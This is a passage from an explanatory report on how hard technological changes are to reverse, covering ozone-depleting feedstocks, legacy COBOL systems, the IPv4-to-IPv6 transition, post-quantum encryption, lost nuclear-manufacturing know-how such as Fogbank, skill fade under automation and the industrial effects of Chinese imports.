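Part of the growth comes from replacing HFCs. Many of the newer coolants are hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly in the air, but factories make some of them from carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone. Carbon tetrachloride was once the main raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12, so experts expected demand for it to fall after the ban. Instead, its use as a feedstock grew by 4–5% a year between 2014 and 2024, and about 4.3% of production escapes. Makers of a plastic used in electric car batteries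 are also using more of another ozone-depleting feedstock.

Reimann and colleagues projected emissions under three assumptions about leakage from 2024. The last column shows when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions would return to their 1980 level.

| Feedstock leakage | Emissions in 2050, in thousand tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
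| Current rates | 63 | 2073 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| None | 15 | 2065 |

Current leakage would thus delay recovery by about seven years (range 6 to 11). This estimate depends on guesses about future demand, particularly the assumption that carbon tetrachloride production will grow by 4% a year until 2034 and then level off. The remedy is less uncertain. If every plant performed as well as the panel thought good plants did in the 1990s, almost all of the delay would disappear. Even so, the treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

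### When the ozone layer will recover

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). A new assessment is replacing those projections, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). In November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists said the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century.

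Outside the polar regions, ozone can recover before the chlorine is gone, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. This is why the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would recover over most of the world by 2040, although Reimann and colleagues expect chlorine and bromine to take until at least 2065.

WMO reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared, but the size of the hole still varies widely from year to year. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong polar vortex kept a larger area cold. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger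 if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026) that the hole was shrinking more slowly than scientists had predicted, with no major improvement in recent years. The fall in chlorine suggests that the hole will improve, but weather can hide the improvement for years at a time.

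Recovery of the ozone layer will not undo all the harm to people. Skin cancer can appear decades after exposure to the sun, so people who received extra ultraviolet light in the 1990s will still have a higher risk after the hole closes.

### Monitoring after the ban

Once a government has banned a chemical, official figures show little or no production, even if someone is still making it illegally. Scientists detected the new CFC-11, the feedstock leaks and the excess HFC-23 by measuring the air. They also need decades of consistent readings to distinguish a lasting recovery from the effects of a few years of favourable weather.

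In September 2026 WMO warned that the number of ground stations tracking the ozone layer was falling, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later, the treaty's members discussed building stations to measure the banned chemicals in regions with few of them, particularly in the global South. They agreed that the gaps mattered but did not agree on how host countries would operate the stations, so they adopted no decision.

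## Systems that others depend on: COBOL and IPv4

A spray-can manufacturer could give up CFCs without waiting for anyone else, but users of software and networks often can't switch on their own because other programs, machines and people depend on what they use. The equipment, software and users already committed to a technology are its installed base, and how hard it is to abandon the technology depends on everything connected to it.

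Those connections may lie within one organisation or between many. An agency's old software may contain rules recorded nowhere else, so the agency has to work out what the software does before replacing it. Engineers have known for decades how to build a replacement for IPv4, but each network must still exchange traffic with networks that have not switched.

### Why COBOL programs are hard to replace

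COBOL is a programming language from 1959 that governments and businesses adopted for payrolls, accounts and benefits. It still does these jobs well. The difficulty is that programmers have altered the programs for decades, often because the law changed.

Suppose a pension program subtracts three dollars from every payment marked with code 7. That line may carry out a court settlement from 1983, or it may be a mistake. If the programmer retired without leaving a record, someone has to find out which before writing a replacement. The program may contain thousands of such lines. It may also need to apply repealed laws, because people who retired under them may still receive benefits on the old terms. GAO's 2016 report *Information Technology* listed 162 COBOL subsystems behind US retirement benefits alone.

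An agency also can't switch the old system off while it builds a new one, because pensions have to go out every month. The legislature keeps changing the rules, so programmers must make each change in both the old system and the unfinished one.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three systems each most needed to modernise. The agencies named 69, and GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies the 11 in greatest need. The 11 systems cost about $754 million a year to run, and eight use old languages such as COBOL. Seven have known security flaws that the agencies cannot fix without modernising the systems. The table shows five of the 11.

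| What the system does | Age of system (years) | Age of oldest hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 | 2 years |
| Processes taxes | 59 | 1 year |
| Supports clinics and patient records | 55 | 1 year |
| Processes taxes | 51 | 6 months |
| Helps run dams and power plants | 23 | 23 years |

In four of these cases the agency has replaced the machines and kept the software. New hardware can run old programs, so an agency can buy it without anyone having to understand the programs.

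Agencies do sometimes finish the harder job of modernising a system. In 2019 they named the 65 systems most in need of it, and by February 2025 they had modernised 28 (43%). They had finished three of the ten that GAO considered most critical, and the health department did not expect to finish one of the others until 2035. Agencies chose these systems because they were in bad condition, so the rate for ordinary software may be higher.

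### Failed and successful replacements

The US tax service, the IRS, keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. IRS staff cannot see up-to-the-minute account information, and fewer programmers each year have the specialised skills that the file's code requires. The IRS spent about $4 billion on an earlier attempt to modernise its systems, without a complete plan for how the parts would fit together. In January 1997 its chief information officer conceded that the new systems did not work in practice. In 2023 GAO made nine recommendations on the IRS's old technology, including the Master File, and the IRS had carried out none of them by April 2025.

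Since 2001, the Department of Veterans Affairs has abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records system. It began a fourth in 2017. Five medical centres had switched by 2023, when the department paused the work after doctors and patients complained. It has since resumed.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia succeeded in replacing its main banking system. It began in 2008, moved accounts over in stages, and finished about five years later. The project cost more than A$1 billion, against an original budget of A$580 million. However, a bank can withdraw an awkward old product and move the customers to a similar one, while the IRS has to apply every rule that Congress enacts.

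### Unemployment benefits in 2020

In late March 2020, as businesses closed because of Covid-19, more than six million Americans claimed unemployment benefits in one week. The record before the pandemic was 695,000. State systems could not handle the volume, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

COBOL was only part of the problem. Florida's new system, introduced in 2013 at a cost of about $77 million, also failed under the load. But the economist Michael Navarrete found longer delays in states whose systems used COBOL. He estimated that card spending there fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to other states. The estimate is uncertain because states with old systems may have differed in other ways that affected spending.

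The old systems also limited what Congress could do. Some legislators wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but the Labor Department warned that many states could not reprogram their systems quickly enough to calculate individual amounts. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, which paid most recipients more than they had earned at work.

### What AI changes

AI may make it easier to find the hidden rules. In 2024 researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, had language models explain old code line by line. The code came from a health records system written in MUMPS, the language behind the veterans' system, and from programs in mainframe assembly language, which the IRS also uses. The explanations were mostly accurate and useful, though less so for assembly language. No automatic measure reliably identified the bad ones, so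 people still had to check them.

AI models have become much better at programming since then, and translating COBOL into a modern language is probably no longer the hardest step. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic said its coding tool could speed up such projects, and shares in IBM, which makes the mainframes that run much of this code, fell by about 13% in a day. The fall reflected investors' expectations, but the agencies' own timetables for the worst systems ran as late as 2035 in GAO's 2025 review.

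Much of the remaining work is proving that the new program does what the old one did. The usual method is to run both on the same cases and investigate every difference. The IRS handles roughly 160 million individual returns a year, so a translation that processed 99.99% of them correctly would still get 16,000 wrong. Some differences will turn out to be mistakes in the old program, and officials then have to decide whether the law requires them to keep paying people the wrong amount. A literal translation also leaves the rules as obscure as before, even though more programmers can read the new language.

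### Why IPv6 did not displace IPv4

Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs a numerical address. An address in Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. By 1990 engineers could see that this would not be enough. They chose a successor, IPv6, in 1994 and published a full specification in December 1998. IPv6 addresses have 128 binary digits, which allows enough addresses for any foreseeable number of devices.

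*Whatever happened to IPv6?* (Huston, 2025) reports that in the early 1990s nobody thought the move from IPv4 to IPv6 could take more than five years. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, now projects that it will take about fifty.

IPv4 and IPv6 do not interoperate directly, so a device with only an IPv4 address cannot reach a service with only an IPv6 address unless something between them translates. A network that adopted IPv6 therefore had to keep running IPv4 as well, and it got little in return. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains that IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4. Software makers and internet providers each had no reason to support IPv6 before the other did.

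Early adopters of IPv6 could end up worse off. To cross the parts of the internet that still used IPv4, they wrapped IPv6 traffic inside IPv4 traffic. One common method of doing this failed in 20–30% of connections, and another failed in about 40%.

Meanwhile, address sharing relieved the shortage. With network address translation (NAT), a household or a mobile operator connects many devices through one public address, and a router tracks which device each message belongs to. A network could install NAT without anyone else's cooperation. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out at the start of 2011, but by 2024 about 20 billion devices were sharing some 3 billion addresses, or roughly seven to each.

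IPv6 use has nevertheless grown. Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 passed 50% for the first time on March 28, 2026. The average across several sources was 43%. The share was 73% in France but 10% in Spain. According to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), established providers wanted to recover what they had spent on IPv4, while newer ones such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start.

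These figures measure adoption of IPv6 and don't show how many people have stopped using IPv4. Most people who have IPv6 can still use IPv4, and a website that dropped IPv4 today would lose about half its potential visitors. IPv4 can't disappear without cutting some people off until everyone has IPv6, which will happen in about 2045 if adoption keeps growing linearly.

### When switching pays

An example shows why such a change can stall. Suppose a network pays 30 to switch and gains 50 if every other network has switched, or proportionally less if only some have.

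| Share already switched | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 30 | −25 |
| 40% | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 60% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| 100% | 50 | 30 | +20 |

A network benefits from switching only once more than 60% of networks have switched. Each would be better off by 20 if they all switched together, but none has a reason to go first.

The threshold depends on the costs and gains. A new network with no old equipment might pay only 10, making the switch worthwhile once 20% have switched. This is one reason adoption can rise slowly instead of stopping completely. Address sharing raises the threshold by reducing the gain from switching. If it cuts the full gain from 50 to 35, the threshold rises to 86%. If it cuts the gain to 25, switching is never worthwhile, even when everyone does it.

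In that last case, staying with IPv4 would not be a mistake by Liebowitz and Margolis's test for lock-in, because switching would cost more than it gained. The price of IPv4 addresses gives their view some support. It stayed at about $26 to $42 an address in 2024, which APNIC reads as a sign that supply was meeting demand. But the price doesn't include some of the costs of sharing addresses. For example, programmers have to write extra code so that devices behind different routers can find each other, and everyone who uses their software bears part of that cost.

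### Sweden's change to the right

Sweden shows how a single authority can get past the threshold. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although drivers in neighbouring Norway and Finland kept to the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. In an advisory referendum in 1955, 83% of voters rejected switching to the right, but parliament approved the switch in 1963 and set a date four years ahead.

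Before dawn on Sunday, September 3, 1967, the Swedish government cleared most traffic from the roads. At 4:50 the remaining drivers stopped, crossed to the right-hand side and waited until 5:00 to drive on. Workers changed about 360,000 road signs, and bus companies bought or rebuilt thousands of buses so the doors opened on the correct side. The change cost about 628 million kronor, or roughly $120 million at the time. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, but returned to their earlier level within about two years.

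Under the government's order, nearly all drivers switched to the right within ten minutes, so no one had to go first. Gradual change was impossible because a driver who switched early would have caused a crash. Since everyone knew the date, road crews could put up signs in advance and cover them until the night. Once most drivers were on the right, the risk of a collision gave the rest a strong reason to switch too.

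The internet's predecessor, the Arpanet, made a similar switch when it was small. Its original addresses allowed at most 256 nodes. On January 1, 1983, its operators shut down every node and restarted it with the protocol the internet still uses, according to Huston's *IPv6* (2012). The US Defense Department could order the switch because it controlled the Arpanet, but nobody has that power over the internet.

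A fixed date solves the problem of who goes first, but the replacement still has to work. The British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system over one weekend in April 2018. Many could not use their accounts properly for weeks, and the failure cost the bank £330 million. TSB had not tested the new software well enough, whereas Sweden was changing a rule that any driver could understand.

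### Retiring older encryption

Governments and companies are now trying to retire much of the encryption that protects the internet. Two computers that have never communicated before use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and digital signatures to prove their identity. A large quantum computer could break the methods most widely used for both, so engineers have developed post-quantum methods, which rely on different mathematics.

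In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to The Hacker News (2026). The earlier target for the whole government was 2035.

The risk then became more urgent for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. On December 5, 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some existing cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. They said in a joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had expected to need several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum methods. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Three days before the announcement,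 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their transition too. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and five other companies supported the government's push (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Post-quantum encryption has spread much faster than IPv6. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), by the network company Cloudflare, reports that it protected most of the human traffic Cloudflare handled by late October 2025. A browser and a website choose an encryption method each time they connect, and they use an older method if either doesn't support the new one, so early adopters lose little. A few companies also make most browsers and host many of the largest websites, so they could update both ends of a connection.

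The same flexibility makes the older methods hard to retire. As long as a website still accepts them, an attacker may be able to trick both sides into using one, so operators eventually have to turn them off (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That will cut off any device that cannot be updated. Signatures are harder to replace than key agreement because they depend on long-lived keys and on certificates from other organisations. The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, so the stock of equipment without them will at least stop growing in those systems.

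The replacements may themselves need replacing. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the method does not break the standards in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The NSA therefore stresses keeping track of where each cryptographic method is in use and being able to replace it. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that are easy to correct.

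Spies can store encrypted traffic now and read it once they can break the encryption. Even a complete switch from the old methods would protect only what people send afterwards, and no later decision could make the stored copies secret again.

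## Lost technical knowledge and the cost of recovering it

Agencies that struggled to replace their COBOL programs still had the old ones running. Restoration, the third sense of reversal, is harder when people have stopped doing something they learned largely through practice. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully record. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can explain how, and nobody learns to ride from a manual. Unlike explicit knowledge, which can be kept in a library for a century, tacit knowledge disappears if the people who have it retire or die without training successors.

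### Could people "uninvent" nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. The physics would remain in textbooks, but if all design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody who had done it would be left, and later builders would have to reinvent much of it. This qualifies a common argument against nuclear disarmament, that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

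Part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is that the first bomb was harder to build than its physicists expected. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

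Copying the atomic bomb was also hard, even for countries that had the design. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists trying to copy it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China but needed several years to master it.

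These histories cannot show how much of the delay came from missing skill, because most of the programmes had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more people and money than the design did.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that computer models could not replace judgement formed by testing real bombs. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to say this, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny it. The designers also said that when the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, some senior staff left and those who remained grew more confident in their computer programs. When testing resumed, it showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the warheads. So people who have stopped practising may not notice that their judgement has become less reliable.

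Later builders would still have two advantages over the first ones. They would know that a bomb is possible, which justifies spending money on it and persisting after failures. They would also have better tools, including fast computers and precise machinery that they could buy. The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that such advantages matter. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them took less time than the United States had.

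An American experiment in the 1960s is also evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design to design a credible weapon using only public information. They succeeded in about three years, but they never had to build it, and when they wanted to run an experiment, Livermore's experts told them what the result would be.

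Iraq began trying to build a nuclear bomb in the mid-1970s and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed instruments from Western companies, but it still had no bomb by 1991. Inspectors found that a lack of skilled staff had held the program back. An Israeli air raid that destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981 had also delayed it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of the objection. They add that builders could learn some of the skills by working in nuclear power plants or with conventional explosives, and that a crude bomb might need less skill than the sophisticated ones governments have wanted. They still argue that rebuilding an arsenal after a long gap would take time and effort, perhaps enough for other countries to notice. This would be an advantage for people who want disarmament to last. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge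 among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### Fogbank

The United States unintentionally lost the ability to make one part of its nuclear warheads, a secret material code-named Fogbank. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead that submarines carry. The Department of Energy decided to end production in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot facility for test batches.

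In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA by then had few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new plant early, practise making Fogbank in the pilot facility, and develop a substitute material.

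The NNSA carried out none of the three measures properly. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the two years set aside for relearning the process. The NNSA paused work at the pilot facility after 2003 to spend the money on other warheads. It dropped the substitute for Fogbank because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

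In March 2007 the NNSA found that its final batches of Fogbank were faulty. According to a Los Alamos article summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the new process had made the material too pure. The old process had left in an impurity that Fogbank needed to work in the warhead, so engineers had to change the new process to put it back.

This goes beyond the usual idea of tacit knowledge, because the original workers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered. It stayed in by accident as long as they repeated the same process. Interviewing all of them before they retired might not have revealed its importance.

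The NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, eight years after it decided to resume production. The first refurbished W76 was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million.

| Extra cost | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fixing Fogbank production | 22 |
| Developing a substitute | 23 |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby | 24 |

Part of the standby money paid to maintain the skills of the technicians waiting to assemble the warheads. The standby total was small relative to the programme's estimated cost, which ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion depending on the year.

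The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that any new plant for a complex material has problems, but that the loss of experienced staff had made them worse. The center blamed bad management. Both explanations are compatible with lost knowledge, because better managers would have left more time to relearn the process but would not have removed the need to relearn it.

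Letting the skill lapse might even have been reasonable. The first two items in the table come to $45 million, or $4.5 million for each of the roughly ten years between the end of production and the decision to resume it. If keeping a team and a plant at work would have cost more than that, stopping and relearning was cheaper, leaving aside the new building and the delay. But the department would have had to make this comparison before it dismantled the plant, when it did not expect to need more Fogbank.

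### Plutonium pits

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, in the US nuclear arsenal, at times more than 1,000 a year. Federal agents raided it in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes, and production stopped later that year. The government eventually demolished the plant.

Unlike Fogbank's makers, Rocky Flats left extensive records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) reports that hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures survive in a vault in Denver. Los Alamos also employed people who had made small numbers of pits for research. The laboratory made about 30 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011, then stopped again. In October 2024 the NNSA approved the first new pit for the current programme.

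Thirty-seven years after Rocky Flats stopped making pits, the United States can make them but not in large numbers. Federal law calls for at least 80 a year by 2030, but the NNSA told Congress in 2021 that it could not meet that date. In February 2026 GAO reported that pit production still lacked an integrated master schedule, which GAO had recommended in 2020, and a life-cycle cost estimate that met GAO's standards (Breaking Defense, *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023*, 2026).

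Lost skill only partly explains why it has been slow and expensive to resume making pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Plutonium is dangerous, safety rules are stricter than in the 1950s, and new buildings for handling it take a long time and a lot of money to build. For years the government also had little need to hurry, because pits age slowly and it could reuse old ones. Records help people learn the work, but the government still has to build the factory and train the workers.

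Los Alamos now also tries to record what experts know before they leave, partly by filming technical interviews. The article *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes this work.

### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain kept its submarine shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness but let much of the workforce go. The government ordered the last of its Vanguard-class submarines in 1992 and did not order the first three of the next class, the Astute, until 1997. The yard employed about 13,000 people at the start of the 1990s and about 3,000 a decade later. Those who left included many experienced designers and managers.

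By 2003 the Astute programme was years behind schedule. The Ministry of Defence agreed to pay another £430 million, and the builder, BAE Systems, accepted £250 million of extra costs. The American submarine company Electric Boat sent engineers to help. Because the United States had continued to design and build nuclear submarines, they could supply experience that Barrow had lost. In 2009 the first boat, HMS *Astute*, was still almost five years late, and the first three were about £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget. *Astute* entered service in 2010.

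The gap in orders was one of several causes of the overrun. John Schank and colleagues explained in a 2011 study for the research organisation RAND that the ministry had cut its own engineering staff and given more responsibility to a contractor that had never led such a project. The yard was also using new three-dimensional design software, which took longer to master than expected. More experienced staff might have coped better with these changes, but the overrun still reflects more than the cost of lost skill. Suppliers had disappeared too, a problem that affects whole industries.

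### Skills that fade while a machine does the work

People can also lose a skill while still doing the same job if a machine takes over part of the work. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

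The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the system to direct their attention and looked less carefully without it.

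The study cannot establish that explanation. It had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload. One reason to suspect this is that doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier (last row of the table), although randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but could not adjust for everything.

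Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, doctors may not have lost the underlying skill. They were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice. They may have become less vigilant, which could be easier to correct than a lost skill. To find out, researchers would have to remove the AI and see whether, and how quickly, detection recovered.

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and gradually took away the automated systems. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognising a failed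 instrument.

The study was small and did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Practice does seem to affect handling too. In a study of 126 airline pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) found that long-haul pilots flew a manual landing approach less precisely than short-haul pilots, who take off and land far more often. Occasional manual flying may preserve some skills better than others, because a pilot who steers by hand while the computer still displays the route gets no practice at navigating.

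### How the US Navy brought back navigation by the stars

Celestial navigation is a way to find a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. A sailor uses a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon, notes the exact time, and looks up the star's position in an almanac. One measurement places the ship somewhere on a line across the chart. A measurement of a second star gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. A skilled navigator can fix the ship's position to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to a few metres.

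The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in 1998, and the Navy stopped teaching the subject elsewhere in 2006. It later became concerned that an enemy could jam or disable GPS. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy brought the subject back in 2015.

This restoration was quick and cheap because the skill had survived outside the Navy's classrooms. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its students needed it for their licence exams. Many serving officers had learned it before 1998. Sextants were still on sale, and the US and British governments still published the almanac every year. The method can also be taught well from a textbook. Using a sextant on a moving deck takes practice, but a beginner can check each result against GPS and correct mistakes immediately.

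The academy restored only part of what it had dropped. Students now got a few hours of lectures on the basics instead of the demanding course earlier classes had taken. That may be enough for a backup, but an officer with this training is less skilled than one who took sightings every day.

### When lost knowledge is cheap to recover

The Naval Academy went 17 years without teaching celestial navigation, about as long as the United States went without making usable Fogbank, but restored it far more easily. The length of the gap therefore does not explain the differences between these cases. A gap matters mainly because people retire and equipment disappears during it. An organisation can recover a skill after a long gap if other institutions keep the people and equipment, but a decade can be too long if it employs the only people who know the process and owns the only plant.

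Surviving equipment helps less when the experienced people have left, as happened at Barrow. Experienced people can come from elsewhere, as the engineers from Electric Boat did, but few outsiders can help with a secret programme such as Fogbank. Nuclear power stations have a similar problem, because trained staff soon find other work or retire after a reactor closes.

Regular practice is the most direct safeguard, provided that people practise the part they would have to do alone. It also exposes faults while experienced colleagues are still there to explain them. But practice costs money every year and helps only if somebody wants the old method back. That makes it easy to cut, as the NNSA did when it moved money away from the Fogbank pilot facility.

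## Lost industrial capacity: offshoring and attempts to rebuild

During Britain's gap in submarine orders, the shipyard at Barrow lost outside suppliers as well as its own staff. Most factories depend on other organizations in this way. A chip plant, for example, needs firms to repair its machines, makers of very pure chemicals and colleges that train technicians, preferably nearby. Because this capacity is spread across many organizations, no single firm decides whether to keep it.

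### The industrial commons

Gary Pisano and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School called this shared capacity the *industrial commons* in *Restoring American Competitiveness* (2009). The name refers to the pasture that a town's farmers shared and could ruin if each grazed too many animals. Shih told Harvard Magazine that American companies had given up capabilities because "they didn't matter to them individually at the time". Some of those capabilities later proved essential for new products. For instance, an American company invented the screen of Amazon's Kindle e-reader, but a Taiwanese firm manufactured it because the skills to make flat screens had moved to Asia.

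Suppose ten factories buy from the same toolmaker, which needs at least six customers to stay in business, and each factory would save $1 million a year by moving abroad. When the fifth one leaves, the toolmaker closes, its staff find other work, and the remaining factories have another reason to go. Once all ten have moved, each is better off by its own accounts, but the toolmaker's workers are worse off, as is any later company that would have needed a toolmaker nearby. Reversing the move is hard because at least six factories would have to return together to support a new toolmaker, even though they could leave one at a time.

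*Does America Really Need Manufacturing?* (Pisano and Shih, 2012) criticised companies for deciding where to manufacture on narrow financial grounds. Better accounting would help a company that later needs the lost skills itself, but it would not have saved the toolmaker, because the factories did not bear the loss.

### What Chinese imports did to American workers and towns

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the effects of this "China shock" by comparing commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, measure each zone's exposure as

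Exposure = Σ sⱼ × (ΔMⱼ / Aⱼ)

where sⱼ is the share of local jobs in industry *j* in 2000, ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports from China in that industry from 2000 to 2007, and Aⱼ is the size of the US market for its products in 1991. Suppose 10% of a town's jobs are in furniture, where Chinese imports grew by 20% of the market, and 5% are in toys, where they grew by 40%. The town's exposure is 2 + 2 = 4 percentage points.

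Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product, which would help local factories too. To separate the effect of rising demand from that of China's own growth, the researchers used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict the growth in US imports.

Competition from China levelled off around 2010, but the damage lasted much longer. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment rates and income per person in the more exposed places were still depressed in 2019. The 2025 study followed individual workers as well as places. The table shows its estimates for a place one standard deviation more exposed than another, a large but not extreme difference.

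| Effect, in percentage points | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, relative to the working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, relative to the same population | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, relative to the same population | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age population in work | −1.4 | Just over −1 |

Exposed places therefore regained as many jobs as they had lost, but not the factories. The new jobs were mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, which generally pay less than manufacturing. Many went to people who had been children in 2000 or to immigrants starting their first American job. The population also grew faster than in less exposed places, so the share of people in work stayed lower.

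People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did worse than the places they lived in. By 2019 their employment rate had mostly caught up with that of manufacturing workers in less exposed places, but they were less likely to hold well-paid jobs. Those who had initially earned the least lost the most employment. Exposure also made manufacturing workers less likely to move to other regions, although economists had expected displaced workers to do so.

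According to an article published by AEI, a free-market think tank, these studies cannot show the overall effect of trade because they compare places with each other. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A town exposed to trade can fall behind other towns even if trade makes the country as a whole richer.

### Rare earths at Mountain Pass

The rare earths are 17 metals used in electronics, weapons and electric cars. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium (together NdPr), go into powerful magnets. A producer has to mine the ore, concentrate it, separate the elements chemically, refine them into metal and then make the magnets.

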